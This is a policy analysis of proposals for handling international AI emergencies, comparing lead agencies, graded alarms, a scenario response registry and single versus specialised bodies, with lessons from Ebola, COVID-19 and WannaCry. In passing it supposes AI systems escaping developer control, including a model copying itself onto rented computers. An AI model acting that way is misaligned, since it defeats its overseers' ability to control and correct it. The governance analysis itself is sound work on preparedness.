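The first possible lesson is to decide who will lead before an emergency begins. In West Africa, some people sent to fight Ebola did not know whom they reported to. For AI, the lead would be an institution that companies and other governments expect to coordinate them. Wilkinson and colleagues favour the government AI safety and security institutes, which already test models and have agreements with developers. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to give these institutes formal crisis mandates and more money.

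WannaCry offers some support for this idea. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was new, but its technical credibility let it coordinate the national response. Even so, some hospital trusts shut down their own systems because central advice came too late. The lesson applies to AI emergencies if the lead can reach companies and operators within hours at most, and if they will follow its advice. A government could arrange this at home, but WHO's experience is discouraging for an international lead, since many governments ignored its travel advice in early 2020.

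A lead agency must also be able to act on unofficial information, as WHO did when it questioned China about Wuhan on the basis of leaks and news reports. For AI, this information could come from employees, cloud providers or researchers who notice strange behaviour. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that outsiders monitor models through their public interfaces, much as financial regulators watch markets for unusual trades. They accept that this would give only a partial view. A model still in training has no public interface, so outsiders would depend on its developer to report problems.

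This lesson applies to AI only if some sign of trouble reaches people outside the company and an official has the right to demand an answer. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to have the power to request data quickly from whoever controls it, much as WHO can ask a state to verify a report. Companies may also be more willing to report on themselves if doing so carries less legal risk. Zhang and colleagues point out that under the EU's Code of Practice, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

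The case for an alarm with several levels comes from January 2020, when WHO's Emergency Committee had to choose between a global emergency and no alarm at all. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes three grades for AI incidents. "Escalate" means an incident needs international coordination, "alert" means other countries should receive information or help, and "discard" means no international response is necessary.

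Gomez and colleagues also borrow the IHR's idea of automatic triggers, such as a single case of smallpox. Their scheme escalates an incident immediately if an AI system assists with weapons of mass destruction, if its weights leak or if its developer loses control of it. Existing laws mostly cover incidents only after they cause harm. Under California's SB 53, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The developer may know about the theft but never find out what the thieves did with the model.

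In a test on ten incidents, the scheme rated five as "escalate", including a state-sponsored espionage campaign that used AI, and two as "alert". It discarded the other three, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. The scheme worked best for sudden, severe events in which AI's role was clear. It worked less well for harms that build up from many small cases, which it caught only by grouping incidents with a common cause.

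A graded alarm could work for AI if governments agree on what each grade means and what they will do in response. Otherwise they could ignore it, as most ignored the COVID-19 alarm in February 2020. Some AI harms also have no clear beginning. OpenAI estimates that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, so an alarm set off by the presence of such harm would never stop. A chronic harm is not an emergency, though a sudden jump in it could be. Gomez and colleagues would trigger the alarm when the rate changes abnormally, which is how banks monitor fraud losses.

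Governments should also arrange money and access terms before an emergency. Most of COVAX's money arrived after rich countries had ordered their vaccines. An AI fund could pay for specialists and equipment in countries that cannot afford them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on open-weight models, suggests that existing bodies such as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons could pool experts, tools and rapid-response money from their members. The access terms would specify who can see a company's records, who receives a fix first and who may use the strongest models for defence.

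Such terms are useful only if planners can roughly predict what responders will need and the supplier's government allows its export. India's halt on vaccine exports showed that a contract does little to secure supplies when the government blocks them. If the US administration again asked to approve each customer of a new model, a foreign hospital that needed the model to find flaws in its systems might have to wait for that approval.

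The health evidence is weakest for the fifth lesson, keeping the monitor independent of those it assesses. The GPMB's ties to WHO seem to have mattered less than its lack of power. Independence may matter more for AI, because a monitor would need companies' unpublished test results, and Wilkinson and colleagues note that regulators largely rely on what developers report or agree to show them. An evaluator that criticizes a company could lose its access, so independence would help only if the monitor also had a legal right to the evidence. The need for independence is also a reason not to let one institute both test models and lead the response, since it might have to admit that its own tests missed the danger.

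### A registry of response plans

Mengesha addresses a narrower problem, which is that in a crisis companies and governments may not know what the others intend to do. Under the proposed Scenario Response Registry, they would tell one another beforehand:

1. An independent technical panel with rotating members writes a library of scenarios.
2. AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies each file an "if-then" plan. It states what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they have committed.
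3. A public authority compares the plans, which are dated and in a standard format, and looks for gaps and overlaps.
4. Participants rehearse the scenarios, and the panel revises the library after exercises and real incidents.

Suppose a model copies itself onto rented computers. The developer might assume that the cloud provider will shut those computers down within an hour, while the cloud provider's plan requires a court order first. Comparing the two companies' plans in advance would expose the conflict before it did any harm. A similar check might have exposed Gavi's mistaken assumption about who would pay to deliver COVAX's vaccines within countries.

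Mengesha would reward good plans with lighter regulation, access to public computing power or eligibility for government contracts. A company might also post a bond, which it would lose if it failed to act when its own trigger was met. The scenarios could be widely available, but only the relevant organizations would see the detailed plans.

Part of the argument for a registry comes from experiments in which players had to contribute money to avoid a catastrophe. When they did not know how much was needed, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted it. According to Mengesha, the uncertainty made each player expect less from the others. The experiments only partly support a registry, because it would reduce doubts about what others will do but leave much of the uncertainty about the danger itself.

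National health plans are also a warning, since many countries completed one but few had a current plan in 2024. Mengesha accepts that companies might file plans they cannot or will not carry out, and that a registry could create false confidence.

Bonds would discourage this, but someone would have to decide whether a trigger had been met. Companies that wrote their own triggers would have a reason to set them high. Rigid triggers can also go unmet in a serious emergency, as when the World Bank's pandemic insurance paid nothing for a major Ebola epidemic.

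The registry could start small, which is its main advantage. It needs a set of scenarios, some willing participants, a reviewer and regular exercises. One country could set it up alone, or two allies such as the United States and the United Kingdom could do it together. Mengesha wants the plans to be compatible across countries, which is easier to achieve than identical rules. The exercises would probably be the most valuable part, because they would show whether an organization can carry out its plan.

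### An emergency mechanism modelled on WHO's committee

The World Internet Conference, which later assessed 24 countries' readiness, made a more ambitious proposal in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025). If experts identified a potentially catastrophic risk, countries would jointly suspend dangerous research, halt deployments or restrict flows of money and technology. This would be part of a wider system centred on the UN. A platform with a mandate from the General Assembly would coordinate the UN's AI work, and international conventions could gradually create binding duties.

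The report cites WHO's Emergency Committee as a model of rapid response, but the committee was slow in January 2020 and can only advise. The AI mechanism would therefore have powers that WHO's members have never given WHO.

Using those powers would be difficult even if governments agreed to them. A country told to suspend its leading AI project would want proof that its rivals had also stopped. Proving this could require the kind of inspection that China refuses to accept.

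A closer copy of WHO's committee might be more realistic. Governments could appoint a standing group of experts who would meet within hours and publish a non-binding judgement. Such advice could achieve more for AI than it did for COVID-19, when containing the virus required action by nearly every government. If one company controls the dangerous system, that company could end the emergency by following the advice. The group could do much less about stolen or open-weight models.

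Wilkinson and colleagues want diplomats to draft modular agreements now, so that when governments are ready to go further, they don't have to negotiate from nothing during a crisis. They point to an amendment on refrigerant gases called HFCs, which existed in draft for years before governments adopted it in 2016. They also hope that if an AI crisis occurs, it will break the current deadlock, much as the Chernobyl disaster led to agreements on nuclear safety.

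COVID-19 weakens that hope. Governments did create the Pandemic Fund and amend the IHR, so Wilkinson and colleagues are too harsh when they conclude that the pandemic produced "little or no durable international architecture". But the Pandemic Agreement is still not in force almost seven years after the outbreak in Wuhan, so a draft agreement would help only if governments had already settled its most disputed terms.

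### Two earlier designs

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) examined the history of trade, environmental and other agreements. They found that a central institution has more political influence and makes participation cheaper, which matters most to poorer countries and civil society groups. It can also prevent contradictions between separate agreements. For example, the treaty that protects the ozone layer long encouraged the use of HFCs, even though they are powerful greenhouse gases.

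However, central institutions are slow to create. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on tariff cuts, while a later round among 125 parties took 91 months. A single institution also gives lobbyists one target, and its failure does more damage. It must also choose between strict rules and wide membership. Cihon and colleagues warned that a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation. They recommended watching whether the existing institutions organized themselves to fill the gaps.

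No one has taken on declaring an international AI emergency, financing a response or leading it. This counts against waiting longer, though it does not show that one body should do all three jobs. The evidence on slowness is about writing rules, and an institution that takes years to negotiate may still act quickly once it exists.

Three years later, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, divided the work differently. They listed eight functions, such as supporting safety research, setting standards, monitoring compliance and widening access to AI, and grouped them into four possible institutions:

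- **A Commission on Frontier AI** would build scientific agreement on risks and opportunities.
- **An Advanced AI Governance Organization** would set standards, help countries apply them and perhaps check compliance.
- **A Frontier AI Collaborative** would develop or buy advanced AI and make it available to countries that lack it.
- **An AI Safety Project** would bring researchers together to work on technical safety.

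The eight functions do not include emergency response. The paper comes closest when it suggests that the Collaborative's systems could repair security flaws in critical infrastructure and identify failures in other AI systems. This would be useful in a crisis, but someone else would have to raise the alarm and direct the response.

The Collaborative is partly modeled on Gavi, and COVAX showed that Gavi's approach fails when donors want the same scarce product. Rich countries want the most advanced AI models and the chips to run them, so in an emergency the Collaborative might get them last.

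Ho and colleagues identify leverage that WHO lacks. Countries could refuse to import AI from places that an international body had not certified, much as they can refuse flights from countries that fail aviation standards. That might persuade a government to join the scheme before a crisis, but it would do little to stop an emergency already under way.

### One body, several, or a named coordinator

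Speed is the best argument for a single AI emergency body. A handoff between institutions that takes several days may do little harm in an outbreak that lasts a year, but the WannaCry ransomware spread worldwide in one day. If separate institutions had to detect an AI emergency, declare it and order a shutdown, much of the damage might occur while they were still contacting one another. The finding that divided responsibility did limited harm in pandemics may therefore not hold for AI.

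A global AI body now has support from industry as well as academics. *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that OpenAI backs one led by the United States with China as a member. In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, Chesterman and Hall (2026) would rather start through the UN because they do not want a few companies or powerful states to decide the technology's future.

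Either version would need authority over companies in the United States and China, and neither government seems willing to grant it. Without that authority, the only thing a single body could do quickly is give advice. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of proposals that draw on nuclear institutions, reports further doubts about an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency. AI changes faster than institutions do, private companies play a much larger part in AI than they did in nuclear technology, and governments do not share a sense of danger like the one that followed Hiroshima.

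Several specialized bodies could start sooner because many of them already exist. WHO would handle a pathogen designed with AI, chemical weapons inspectors a chemical attack, and financial regulators a market collapse. These bodies have legal mandates, trained staff and contacts in the right ministries. Wilkinson and colleagues note that the Financial Stability Board could extend its crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI. If one body failed, the others could continue.

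If a widely used AI model failed, the danger is that no one would recognize the common cause, because banking regulators might see a payments problem while health officials saw a hospital computer fault. Mengesha gives the example of a cyberattack that disables safety systems in biological laboratories, which would cross the boundary between two specialized bodies. A model that escaped its developer's control would not clearly be any specialized body's responsibility.

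A specialized system with one named coordinator is meant to avoid both problems. Each body would keep its own powers, while the coordinator would collect reports, keep a shared record of events and make sure someone took on each task. Governments would give up less control than under a single agency, and companies would know whom to call. The joint team that WHO and Africa CDC use for Ebola shows that separate agencies can at least work from one plan.

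The main evidence against appointing a coordinator for AI emergencies is the ACT-Accelerator, whose Hub had no power over the agencies it coordinated. An AI coordinator with the same limits would find gaps but be unable to fill them. Governments could give it a few specific powers in advance, such as setting deadlines for answers, spending a small emergency fund and assigning tasks that no one has taken up.

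The United States and China would also have to agree on who the coordinator is. Wilkinson and colleagues think rapid-response teams could most easily begin among allied countries' AI institutes, which already trust one another. Such a group could probably start work soon, but a coordinator chosen by American allies might have little influence in China. Wilkinson and colleagues also recommend emergency channels between governments, like the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. A hotline would let the two countries exchange warnings even if they never accepted the same coordinator.
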